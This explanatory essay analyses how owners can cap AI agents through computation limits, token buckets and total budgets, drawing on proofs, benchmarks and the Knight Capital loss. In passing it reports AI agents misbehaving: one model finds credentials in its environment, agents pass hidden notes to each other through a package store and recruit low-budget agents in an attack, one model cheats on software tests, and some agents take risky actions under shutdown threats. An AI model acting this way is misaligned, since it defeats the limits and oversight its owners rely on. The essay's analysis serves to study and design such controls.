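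Physical and technical barriers reduce the total damage. A fire door can confine a fire to the server room. After the Slammer worm, Moore and colleagues recommended that critical networks divide their capacity so that a few machines can't use it all. This would have reduced the disruption even without stopping the infection.

For n × L to be a valid bound, L has to include everything that one act sets off, wherever it happens. Slammer's first packet did almost nothing to the machine it reached, but that machine went on to infect others. Limiting the damage to each machine would not have limited the total damage without also limiting how many machines the worm could reach. A company can set such limits on its own network and in its contracts with suppliers, but usually not for every website that an agent with a browser might visit.

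## What does a limit on computation guarantee about an agent's reasoning?

An owner who can't limit everything an agent might cause could try to limit how much computation it uses. A training limit caps the computation used to make the model, a per-answer limit caps the computation before each reply or action, and a run limit caps the total for the whole job. The purchasing agent's model might have taken 10²⁵ operations to train, and the agent might have 2,000 tokens to think about each order and 10 processor-hours for the year. Setting one of these limits doesn't set the others. With 2,000 tokens per order and no run limit, an agent that places 10,000 orders can use 20 million tokens.

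### What the owner can learn by running a program

Suppose the agent writes a program to tidy the stock records, and the owner wants to know whether the program will ever delete the payroll. No general procedure can answer such questions for programs that may run forever, just as none can answer every question about acquiring rights. But if the program must stop after T steps, the owner can run a copy for T steps on an isolated computer and see whether it deletes the payroll.

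Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a time limit makes several rules checkable in this way. The owner can run a program once to check that it never performs a forbidden action. They can run it with each value of a secret bit and compare the results to check that its published output doesn't depend on the bit. They can run it on all N requests to check that it answers each one in time.

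The verdict covers only those T steps. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody has found such a number below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test an owner has time to run. Whether it would ever open the safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven.

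The owner also has to know what the program will receive from outside. If the program asks a supplier ten yes-or-no questions and acts on the replies, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of replies to test. If it reads web pages, the owner couldn't list all the possible inputs.

### Why checking can't always be quicker than running

Pérez-Acle shows that no checker can quickly and correctly predict every program's behaviour from its code, without running it for the full T steps. The proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs a program that does something other than what the checker predicts.

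1. Suppose a checker needs only 1,000 steps to decide whether any given program will open the safe within its first million steps.
2. Write a program that contains a copy of the checker and can refer to its own code.
3. The program begins by running the checker on itself.
4. If the verdict is "permitted", the program opens the safe. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing more.

The checker returns its verdict long before the millionth step, so the program has time to make the verdict wrong. A checker can avoid this error only by taking so long that the program reaches its step limit before it gets the verdict. An always-correct checker therefore needs about T steps on at least one program, ignoring the overhead of running one program inside another. That program can be short, because its length grows only with the number of digits in T.

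Checking a program can take an enormous amount of time, even if the program runs on a small computer. A machine with m bits of memory can be in 2ᵐ states, and for some of its programs, a checker that is always correct needs roughly that many steps. For 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

However, this result is about the hardest programs. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, a short test was usually right. A checker can also be fast if it is allowed to leave some programs undecided. An owner could then approve the simple programs at once and run the rest in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action.

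*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* extends the analysis to a whole agent that calls other programs as tools. The agent remembers only the last L entries of its history, each entry is a number no larger than B, and every tool has a time limit. The agent can be in at most (B + 3)ᴸ situations, so a simulated run must eventually stop or repeat itself. If someone can decide which tool requests are dangerous, the simulation shows whether the agent ever makes one. If any one of these three limits is removed, the question becomes undecidable again.

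With ten single-digit entries, the limit is about 62 billion situations. A tester who only watches the agent's responses would need to observe 10,000,000,009 situations to be right about every possible agent. Reading the agent's code may help in particular cases, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Most computer scientists think such problems have no fast general method, though nobody has proved it.

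The paper also considers calling a program dangerous based on what it does within s steps, which a guardrail could check. That definition misses a copy of a dangerous program that first wastes s steps. The slow copy can't do damage on a computer that stops it in time, but the agent might send it to a computer that lets it keep running.

### Why a step limit doesn't bound what the agent thinks of

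These proofs concern what an owner can find out about a program. The agent could still have a brilliant or terrible idea in its first thousand steps. To be sure that a cap of T steps rules out a particular feat, the owner needs to know that the feat takes more than T steps, and computer scientists can rarely show this.

Hardness results usually describe the worst case over all inputs, and the case that matters to the agent may be easy. The attack-tree problem is NP-complete, for example, yet Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga solved some cases very quickly. An agent that wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works, not a method for finding the best plan against every company.

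The usual notion of computational hardness doesn't apply to a single question. If the question is which of two suppliers will go bankrupt first, one of two very short programs prints the correct answer. The work is finding out which one, and somebody else may already have done it.

Most hardness claims also depend on unproved conjectures. The best known is that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The diagonal argument above needs no such conjecture, but it concerns programs built to defeat a checker.

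*Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) proves an impossibility result that also doesn't depend on a conjecture. A learner tries to predict the outputs of a hidden function, one input per round, and learns after each guess whether it was right. The cap limits how many additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions of two quantities the learner may perform per round. If the hidden function comes from a family in which some function needs more operations than the cap allows, the learner isn't guaranteed to ever stop making mistakes. This is true even though the learner may choose a new program after every round and the cap doesn't count the computation used to choose it.

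That limit on reasoning is real but modest. A learner that keeps making one error every million rounds counts as a failure, though it might be good enough for almost any practical purpose. The model's cap also excludes operations on a single number, such as rounding or taking a square root, so it doesn't limit all the computing that a cloud provider would bill for.

### What cryptography adds

Cryptography comes closest to guaranteeing that a limit on computation will prevent a specific action, whatever the agent's goals. Suppose the bank accepts payments above €500 only with a code that the manager's phone computes from a secret key of 128 random bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If the agent can test at most 10²⁰ of them, its chance of finding the right one is about 3 in 10 quintillion. The agent is also unlikely to get an easy case, because the phone picks the key at random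 and almost every key is as hard to guess as the hardest.

The calculation assumes that the agent has no better method than guessing. Cryptographers have searched for better attacks on the standard schemes for decades without finding one, which is good evidence that none exists, but they have no proof. A proof that codes of this kind resist every fast attack would also show that P differs from NP. An agent that discovered a shortcut could forge the code while staying within its cap.

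The assumption also covers only mathematical attacks on the code. The agent might instead find the key in a file, as Claude Opus 5 found credentials in its working environment, or persuade the manager to approve the payment. Most of the things an owner worries about don't involve breaking a code, and nobody has a similar estimate of the computation it takes to write a persuasive email or notice an unlocked account.

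### Work done before the run begins

Even if a feat requires a great deal of computation, some of that computation can happen before the capped run. In 2015, researchers attacked a method that websites used to agree on secret keys with their visitors. The method relies on a large prime number, and some websites still supported a weak version with a 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on one prime, the researchers needed only about a minute to break a connection that used it. Many websites shared the same prime, so the researchers could reuse the week's work against all of them.

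A limit of two minutes of computing on similar machines would prevent this attack only if the agent had to start from nothing, because it would then need about a week, or 10,000 minutes. Doing the work in advance is called precomputation, and a limit on each run doesn't count it.

A trained model is itself the product of a very large precomputation. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, estimates that training Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb, the model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 2,000-token answer takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations. Training used more than 20 billion times as many, so a limit on the computation used to write the answer covers only a tiny part of the computation that produced it.

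Agents can also add to this store. Osogami describes an agent that searches through many sequences of steps, finds a good one, and then retrains its model to carry out the whole sequence without searching. It can then produce the sequence within a much smaller per-answer limit. It could also save the sequence in a file for itself or another agent. He points out that in such a system, training and use are no longer clearly separate, and it isn't obvious where one run ends and the next begins.

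The idea of bounded optimality, from the 1990s, helps explain why an agent can be so capable under a tight limit on computation. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, defines a bounded-optimal agent as one that behaves as well as possible given its computing resources. The paper contrasts this with a chess program that would eventually choose the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. If stopped after a minute, that program could play terribly. A bounded-optimal program is the best one for the machine and the time available, and its designers may have used far more computing to find it than it will ever use to play.

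An owner can stop further precomputation by keeping the model's weights fixed and deleting its notes between runs. This doesn't remove what the model learned in training, and a purchasing agent would be less useful if it forgot which suppliers were unreliable.

### What written reasoning adds

Per-answer limits on today's models are usually set in tokens, and researchers have proved results about what such a limit rules out. Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another, so a model with 80 layers performs 80 stages in sequence, however long or difficult the question is.

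Written reasoning, or chain of thought, lets the model compute more. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can pass a result through the layers again and build on it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this adds by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of stages and a moderately growing number of gates, including gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. The table gives the main results for a question of n tokens, assuming that the model's numbers become slightly more precise as n grows.

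| Written steps | Problems the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and perhaps more |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of n |
| No limit | Everything that a computer can solve |

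*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can do anything a Turing machine does in t steps. A Turing machine can in turn reproduce the transformer's work in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. A cap on written tokens therefore caps computation, but the number of tokens may understate the work by a good deal.

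In the proof, the transformer's tokens record everything the Turing machine has done, so it needs no other memory. To read the current tape square, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to get its position, finds the last time the head was there, and retrieves what the machine wrote then.

*Pandora's Toolbox* treats a model's reasoning as part of one long calculation in much the same way. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a related result, that T written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with T gates. In its experiments on a task with five possible answers, where each step depends on the one before, models without written reasoning mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing.

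An owner can't conclude that an agent is safe just because it is forbidden to reason in writing. It is an open question whether TC⁰ excludes any problem that a computer can solve in reasonable time. Most researchers believe that it does, and the advantage of written reasoning in the table depends on their being right. Transformers whose numbers have a fixed precision provably can't tell, for strings of every length, whether most of the symbols are 1s. This result doesn't depend on the open question, but it is unlikely to reassure an owner much.

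The theorems also apply to a fixed model as its inputs grow without limit. For inputs up to any given length, a large enough network could in principle store all the answers in its weights. The proofs therefore don't show that a model will fail on the questions it would get in an office, and a company could replace the model with a bigger one.

A limit on written tokens also misses reasoning that the model doesn't write down. A looped transformer sends its internal results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. According to work discussed in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such a model can match deterministic written reasoning with the same number of passes. To cover both designs, the owner would have to count either passes through the layers or operations.

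### Can many short runs replace one long one?

An agent with a tight per-answer limit might answer the same question many times and take a vote among the answers. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is almost useless for some questions. The paper's task is to find which of two points in a network connects to a starting point. The purchasing agent would face such a task if it had a jumbled list of which firm owns which and had to work out which of two suppliers belongs to a certain parent company.

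Assuming that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve with very little memory, there are problems that one sufficiently long chain of thought can always solve, but on which a vote among many chains of fixed length does hardly better than a coin toss. This holds even if the number of chains grows as a power of the size of the network.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also study a simplified model in which each reasoning step looks up one point's neighbours. If the network is two separate paths of length 100, in random order, a run that makes 99 look-ups can always get the answer, while a run that makes 49 or fewer is right exactly half the time. In another network, every junction offers a short route and a long one. With too few look-ups per run, the number of runs needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Their experiments with small transformers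 and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, are consistent with these results. Over some range of lengths, a slightly shorter chain of reasoning needed many more parallel runs to make up for it.

This helps an owner who relies on per-answer limits, but it holds only if the runs are independent until the vote. If each run can leave a note about where it stopped, ten runs of ten look-ups can form one long chain that no single run could finish. The owner therefore has to prevent the runs from sharing notes, but OpenAI's agents managed to leave one another messages through a store of software packages.

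Other jobs divide easily. For example, eighty-one agents can each examine one smart contract without waiting for the others. Osogami describes several people who run the same agent without knowing of one another. If the agent's search involves chance, every extra copy makes it more likely that one of them finds the best solution, or a loophole that breaks an important rule. A limit on computation per answer doesn't restrict this.

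### How much performance a budget buys

Because theory establishes so little about ordinary tasks, owners have to measure how an agent's performance changes with its computing budget. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of seven models on simulated cyberattacks, including one that required 32 steps to take over a company's network. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens used, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

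Because progress grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, a cap on tokens is a weak control over that range. If ten times as many tokens bring at most 59% more progress, cutting the budget by 90% reduces progress by at most 37%. Halving the budget removes only about 30% as much progress as the 90% cut does. The owner might give up a lot of useful work for a fairly small reduction in what an attacker could do.

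The choice of model affected progress more than the token budget did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. The newer model's best run reached 22 steps. An owner who set a 10-million-token cap in 2024 and later changed only the model would have allowed almost six times as much progress.

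These figures come from simulated networks without active defenders, so we can't use them to predict how far the agents would get against a real company. If step 22 gives access to the payroll, the owner should judge the risk by the best run, not the average. Osogami adds that we know much less about how performance grows with computation during use than with computation during training, and that the relationship varies with the task, the model and the way it searches. An owner therefore can't assume that the cyberattack results will hold for drug design, or even for routine purchasing.

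### How a fixed cap loosens

Models improve partly because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, then after t years a cap of B operations allows what would originally have taken

B × gᵗ.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap on computation will allow the equivalent of 3³ = 27 times as much computation after three years. With a sixfold yearly improvement, the multiple is 6³ = 216.

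Estimates of g vary widely. In 2024, a team that included researchers at Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which makes g about 2.8 a year. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, or a g of about 5.3 to 1.8. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that g had reached about 4. Over three years, the 2024 confidence interval alone implies that computation under the same cap would become between 6 and 147 times as effective.

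A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that no single rate of improvement applies to models of all sizes. They found that much of the historical gain came from replacing an older type of network with transformers, and that this advantage grows with the amount of computation. Small models improved much more slowly than the headline figure implies, so a cap on them may loosen less than a cap on the largest models.

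All these figures are for training. Efficiency in use can change at a different rate. For example, the number of tokens used per successful exploit fell by 70% over four versions of Claude. Efficiency can't keep growing forever, because every task requires some minimum amount of computation, but for most tasks nobody knows what that minimum is.

To keep a limit equally strict, the owner has to divide it by g every year. With g = 3, a limit of 10 processor-hours becomes 3.3 hours after one year and about 22 minutes after three. If g is actually 6, the limit after three years should be under 3 minutes. Underestimating g leaves the agent with more ability than the owner intended, and overestimating it may stop the agent from doing its job.

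### Training thresholds in law

Some governments use training computation to decide which models need attention. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider then has extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump rescinded it. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers may exceed all of these thresholds, so none of them caps computation.

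The main advantage of such a threshold is that a developer can work out in advance which side of it a model will fall on. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Nobody had to test the model for dangerous abilities, or find out what it wanted, to know that it would exceed the European threshold.

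Osogami explains that a threshold on training computation is reasonable if risk rises gradually with training. For example, if long experience shows that models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations are very safe, models trained with up to 10²⁵ should still be acceptable. He thinks this reasoning has worked fairly well for ordinary language models, which share a similar design. It fails when a new technique gives the same abilities with less training, or when an agent gets much of its ability from reasoning during use. He notes that the thresholds themselves have no firm scientific basis.

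Osogami proposes to limit how many actions an agent may take before a person has to intervene. If experience shows that every sequence of T − 1 actions is very safe, regulators could allow T actions. One advantage is that actions are easier to observe than their effects on the world. The rule adds together the actions of agents that work together, but Osogami has no solution for agents that cooperate by accident.

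But as with any cap set by experiment, safe results up to T − 1 don't show that T is safe, because the shortest harmful plan could take exactly T actions. Osogami also suggests building the limit into the agent's objective so that the agent shuts itself down. That limit would not be a cap in the sense used here, because it would depend on the agent's goals.

### Treaty caps

Some researchers want an international agreement to turn the threshold into a ban. In November 2025, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, published a draft that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Governments would monitor every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. At a typical rate of use, 16 of those chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

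The argument for such a cap is similar to the one for capping an agent. Inspectors need to find the chips, which come from a few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity, rather than judge a model's goals. A low cap would also leave a margin for error, since training Llama 3.1 405B took about 40 times as much computation as the draft would allow.

That margin wouldn't last if training kept getting more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, 10²⁴ operations could produce a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B after about 3.4 years, or after about two if efficiency grew sixfold each year. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make training more efficient. This restriction makes the cap more stable but is much harder to enforce than the cap, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics, which inspectors can't find by looking for electricity use. Governments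 would also have to forbid some research that is useful in medicine or other fields.

Lowering the cap to keep up with gains in efficiency would have the drawback of bringing more universities and small companies under the rules. A developer might also divide the work between several providers so that no single run appears to exceed the limit. Geneson and colleagues cite research on how developers could train large models on cloud services while staying below the American reporting threshold, and on how the providers could detect this. Countries that didn't sign the agreement wouldn't be bound by the cap.

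A training cap also doesn't undo past training. Anyone who has the weights of an existing model can copy them, run the model for longer, give it better tools, or use its output to train another model. To restrict that, a treaty would need to cover computation after training, where a single large job can be split into thousands of ordinary-looking ones.

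## Should a long-running agent have a rate limit or a total budget?

The owner of an agent that runs for months has to decide how large a cap to set and whether to apply it to each day, as a rate limit can, or to the whole run, as a total budget does.

### The token bucket

Engineers often write a rate limit as a token bucket. (These tokens are permits to spend and have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a language model reads.) The bucket holds permission to spend at most b dollars, which is the largest burst the owner allows. Every dollar the agent spends takes a dollar of permission out, and software refills the bucket at r dollars a day until it is full. In any interval of t days, the agent can spend whatever was in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, plus whatever the software adds, which is at most r × t. So

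use in any interval of length t ≤ b + r × t.

A total budget B imposes a simpler condition:

use over the whole run ≤ B.

Suppose the purchasing agent's card has a burst of $200 and a refill of $100 a day. Over a year, the agent can spend up to 200 + 100 × 365 = $36,700. A total budget of $5,000 allows far less over the year, but the agent could spend all of it in the first minute. If the owner imposes both limits, the agent can spend at most the smaller of the two amounts over any period.

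| Time since the start | Rate limit alone | Total budget alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $200 | $5,000 | $200 |
| 1 day | $300 | $5,000 | $300 |
| 30 days | $3,200 | $5,000 | $3,200 |
| 48 days | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 365 days | $36,700 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The total budget becomes the binding limit after day 48. These figures assume that one meter records all the spending, since enforcing a budget across several machines is a separate problem.

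A rule of "$100 per calendar day" lets an agent spend $200 within two minutes, $100 just before midnight and $100 just after. A token bucket with a burst of $100 and a refill rate of $100 per day would allow about $100.14 in the same two minutes.

The size of the burst matters most when a single act that uses a lot of resources does the damage. In the invented case from earlier, the dangerous act uses 10 units. If the agent has to use all 10 at once, a bucket that never holds more than 9 permanently prevents the act, however often it refills. If the agent can spread the 10 units over time, the bucket only delays the act, and the owner needs a total budget of 9 to prevent it.

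### Time to notice

The main purpose of a rate limit is to give people time to step in. If d days pass between the agent's first bad act and the moment somebody stops it,

use before the stop ≤ b + r × d.

If the agent goes wrong on Friday evening and the manager stops it on Monday morning, two and a half days later, it can spend at most $450. With only the total budget, it could spend $5,000 in that time. In the three weeks that the intruder had METR's account, this card would have limited spending to $2,300 instead of about $600,000.

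The owner can also start with the largest acceptable loss, L, and set r ≤ (L − b)/d. A manager who can accept a loss of $1,000 and might be away for ten days should set the refill at no more than $80 a day. To bound harm instead of spending, she has to multiply b + r × d by the gain.

The agent's goal and speed don't affect b or r, but the agent can make d longer by hiding its purchases. The manager could deal with this by having the card expire every Friday unless she has checked the week's orders. The agent could then spend at most $900 between checks, and would have to get past a check to spend more.

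### Knight Capital

The delay may need to be very short if the software works quickly. The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, or roughly $10 million a minute. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. That morning, 212 small customer orders led the router to send millions of orders and trade more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own.

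A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function used to count the shares traded for each customer order and stop when the order was complete, so each order had a total budget. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old function. When the new orders accidentally switched it on, it kept trading without a limit.

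Knight had a $2 million limit on gross exposure in the account where the unwanted positions built up, the kind of limit that would have caught Kerviel. But no software blocked new orders once the account had passed it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. At the average rate that morning, they would have passed $2 million in about a second.

A hard $2 million limit might often have stopped legitimate trading, since Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router within a minute at that average speed.

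Knight relied on people to watch a screen that showed positions after the trades. The screen didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Senior staff saw the large positions when the market opened, but the router kept trading for 45 minutes while the technology team looked for the cause. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them malfunction like the eighth. The delay d therefore has to include diagnosis and failed repairs. An owner can shorten it by letting whoever notices a problem stop the agent before anyone understands the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

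By then, American brokers were already subject to the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in 2010. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a customer or the firm as a whole past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. Brokers must also block orders that are clearly wrong in price or size, whether one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule covers both running totals and bursts, and the controls have to work before an order reaches the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

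### Harm that stays below the limit

A rate limit does little to prevent harm that builds up slowly. Suppose the purchasing agent spends $100 every day and $15 of that is an overpayment to a favoured supplier. No single day's spending looks unusual, but after a year the agent has overpaid by $5,475. A lower rate limit would block legitimate purchases along with the overpayments. A total budget of $5,000 stops the agent after 50 days, when it has overpaid by $750.

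Slow harm may also be non-financial. An agent that copies 20 staff records a day to an outside address will have copied all 5,000 of a large company's records after 250 days. To prevent this, the owner needs a total budget for disclosures. A total budget also limits how many times an agent can try to find a weak point, whereas a rate limit only spreads the attempts out.

The disadvantage is that an honest agent that spends $100 a day also runs out of money after 50 days. The manager will probably renew the budget, and if she does so every 50 days, the agent is back to an average of $100 a day. It gets eight budgets in the first year, or $40,000, which is more than the token bucket allowed. The burst is much larger too, because the agent could spend $5,000 just before a renewal and another $5,000 just after. In general, if the owner renews a budget of B every P days and cancels whatever is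 left over,

use in any interval of length t ≤ 2B + (B/P) × t.

A budget of B that renews on a fixed schedule is a rate limit that allows bursts of up to 2B, because the agent can spend B just before a renewal and B just after it. If a manager instead renews the budget whenever the agent asks, the only limit is how quickly she can approve the requests.

A renewal is a useful safeguard only if the manager might refuse it. She could compare everything the agent has spent since the start with everything the office has received, and might then spot the overpayments. The company could also set a lifetime total that only someone other than the manager can change.

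Asking the agent how much more it needs is unlikely to help much. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models do tasks such as repairing software and managing a warehouse. They replayed each run to the model that had produced it and asked at every step how much more of the budget the task would take, or whether it had become impossible. In all four test environments, every model's estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that failed, the models usually still predicted that they could finish when 60% of the budget was gone, and predicted failure only in the last fifth. A manager who relied on such estimates could end up approving one small top-up after another.

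When Lin and colleagues stopped runs that the model had called impossible, they still saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens on failed runs, and the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is a good way to save money, but it depends on the agent's own report, so an owner can't use it as a cap.

A large budget may not be worth renewing anyway. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR compared what agents and people spend to speed up the training of a small language model. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best agents were cheaper than people only up to about $3,300, and the weakest were never cheaper. On that task, an owner who set a total budget of $3,300 would have given up little. The result covers a single task, METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

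### What agents do when the budget runs low

The bounds on spending hold however an agent behaves. But if the remaining budget is still enough for a dangerous act, the owner needs to know how the agent is likely to spend it.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose budget rises when it gains and falls when it loses. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It can't lose more than it has, so from its point of view an action that brings a gain or loss of R is worth

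max(−m, R),

where m is the money it has left. The agent adds this to what it could expect to earn later if it is still running. The limit on its losses gives it a reason to gamble, and the prospect of later earnings gives it a reason to be careful.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins $10 or loses $10 with equal probability, so on average it pays nothing. An agent with plenty of money should choose silver. But an agent with $1 and one round left will have $2 if it chooses silver. If it chooses gold, it will have either $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. With three rounds left, starting with gold still gives a slightly better average, about $6.88 against $6.50. With ten rounds left, starting with silver is better, since an agent that goes broke in the first round misses the other nine. When the gold coin loses, the agent loses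 its $1 and its owner may have to pay the other $9.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses whatever has the best average result. They also give conditions under which an agent with a small budget puts survival first, typically when it has a long time left. An agent with a very small budget gambles near the end of the run.

Increasing the penalty for a bad result is the obvious remedy, and it doesn't work. In another of their examples, an assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one more answer to give. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100. Since the assistant can lose only 10, the answer's expected value to it is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 points. The expected value is still 9 if the designers raise the penalty to 1,000.

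The designers can increase the reward for an action that can't lead to the bad result. Here that action is asking the user for more detail, which normally earns 1 point and would have to earn more than 9. The assistant might then keep asking questions that it could have answered itself. The method also requires a safe action whose possible results don't overlap with those of the risky action, and such an action may not exist. Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. In one calculation, the agent stopped choosing the risky action when its planning period grew from 100 steps to 200.

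Both remedies depend on the agent's objective, so they don't work for every goal. The owner could instead stop the agent while it still has $500 left, but an agent that could predict this might gamble just before its balance reached $500, as it otherwise might just before zero. As the budget runs down, it would be safer for the owner to withdraw the permissions that make the gamble possible.

The argument also suggests an advantage of rate limits. An agent with an empty token bucket only has to wait for a refill, so it has less reason to gamble than an agent whose run is about to end. But the model doesn't include refills, so nobody has proved this.

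### Do current models behave this way?

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried the coin game on five language models. With three rounds and as much time to think as they wanted, all three reasoning models chose gold. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver, as did the two models without reasoning. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The researchers don't claim statistical significance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also inconsistent in counting the full $10 loss in the ten-round game but not in the three-round one, so it chose the right coin despite a mistake in its calculation.

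In other tests, agents adjusted poorly to their budgets. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 115 questions that called for an expensive research tool. The model never used the tool when its budget was too small to cover it, and used it on only three questions when the budget was about twice what it needed. On questions that cheap sources could answer, a Gemini model still bought the expensive research 1.4% of the time on a tight budget and 19.4% on a loose one. *R³-Bench* (2026), in which models divide one budget among several problems, found that the models often kept to their original strategy after seeing results that should have changed it.

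A low balance won't make an agent gamble if the agent ignores its balance, but owners have a good reason to make agents pay attention to it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that agents that could see their remaining budget adjusted their plans to it and got better results. *SeqRoute* (2026) trained a program to choose between a large and a small model for each request. The program learned to save the large model for when it had budget to spare, but a version that couldn't see the budget didn't learn this. Such improvements make agents more like the rational agent in the coin game, which also gives them its reasons to gamble.

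Agents may also react to the threat of being shut down. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) first tests an agent that manages a company's financial files and is told it will be dismissed if the losses continue. The paper then presents 1,000 test cases of this kind and concludes that leading models "may adopt risky behaviors" under such pressure. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), the threat made agents more cautious and less willing to fetch a treasure as instructed when the route crossed a deadly zone. Both experiments made the threat very plain, and some models may have treated it as part of a game.

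The attack on Hugging Face is a less artificial case. The OpenAI agents that recruited others targeted agents with little budget left. Owners should therefore watch agents most closely when they are nearly out of budget, especially if other agents can reach them.

### How long do agents run unattended?

The best-known measurements bear only indirectly on this question. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes.

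METR published its latest update in November 2026. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would grow about tenfold in a year. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

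Earlier estimates were very uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the model's cheating (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR (2026) reported detecting cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. At that time, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, but the November update added longer ones.

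Some critics think METR's time horizons are misleading even when METR measures them well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data on its own work that the horizon for real research tasks has grown much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's caveat that few of its tasks require efficient use of a limited resource. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent can manage a budget.

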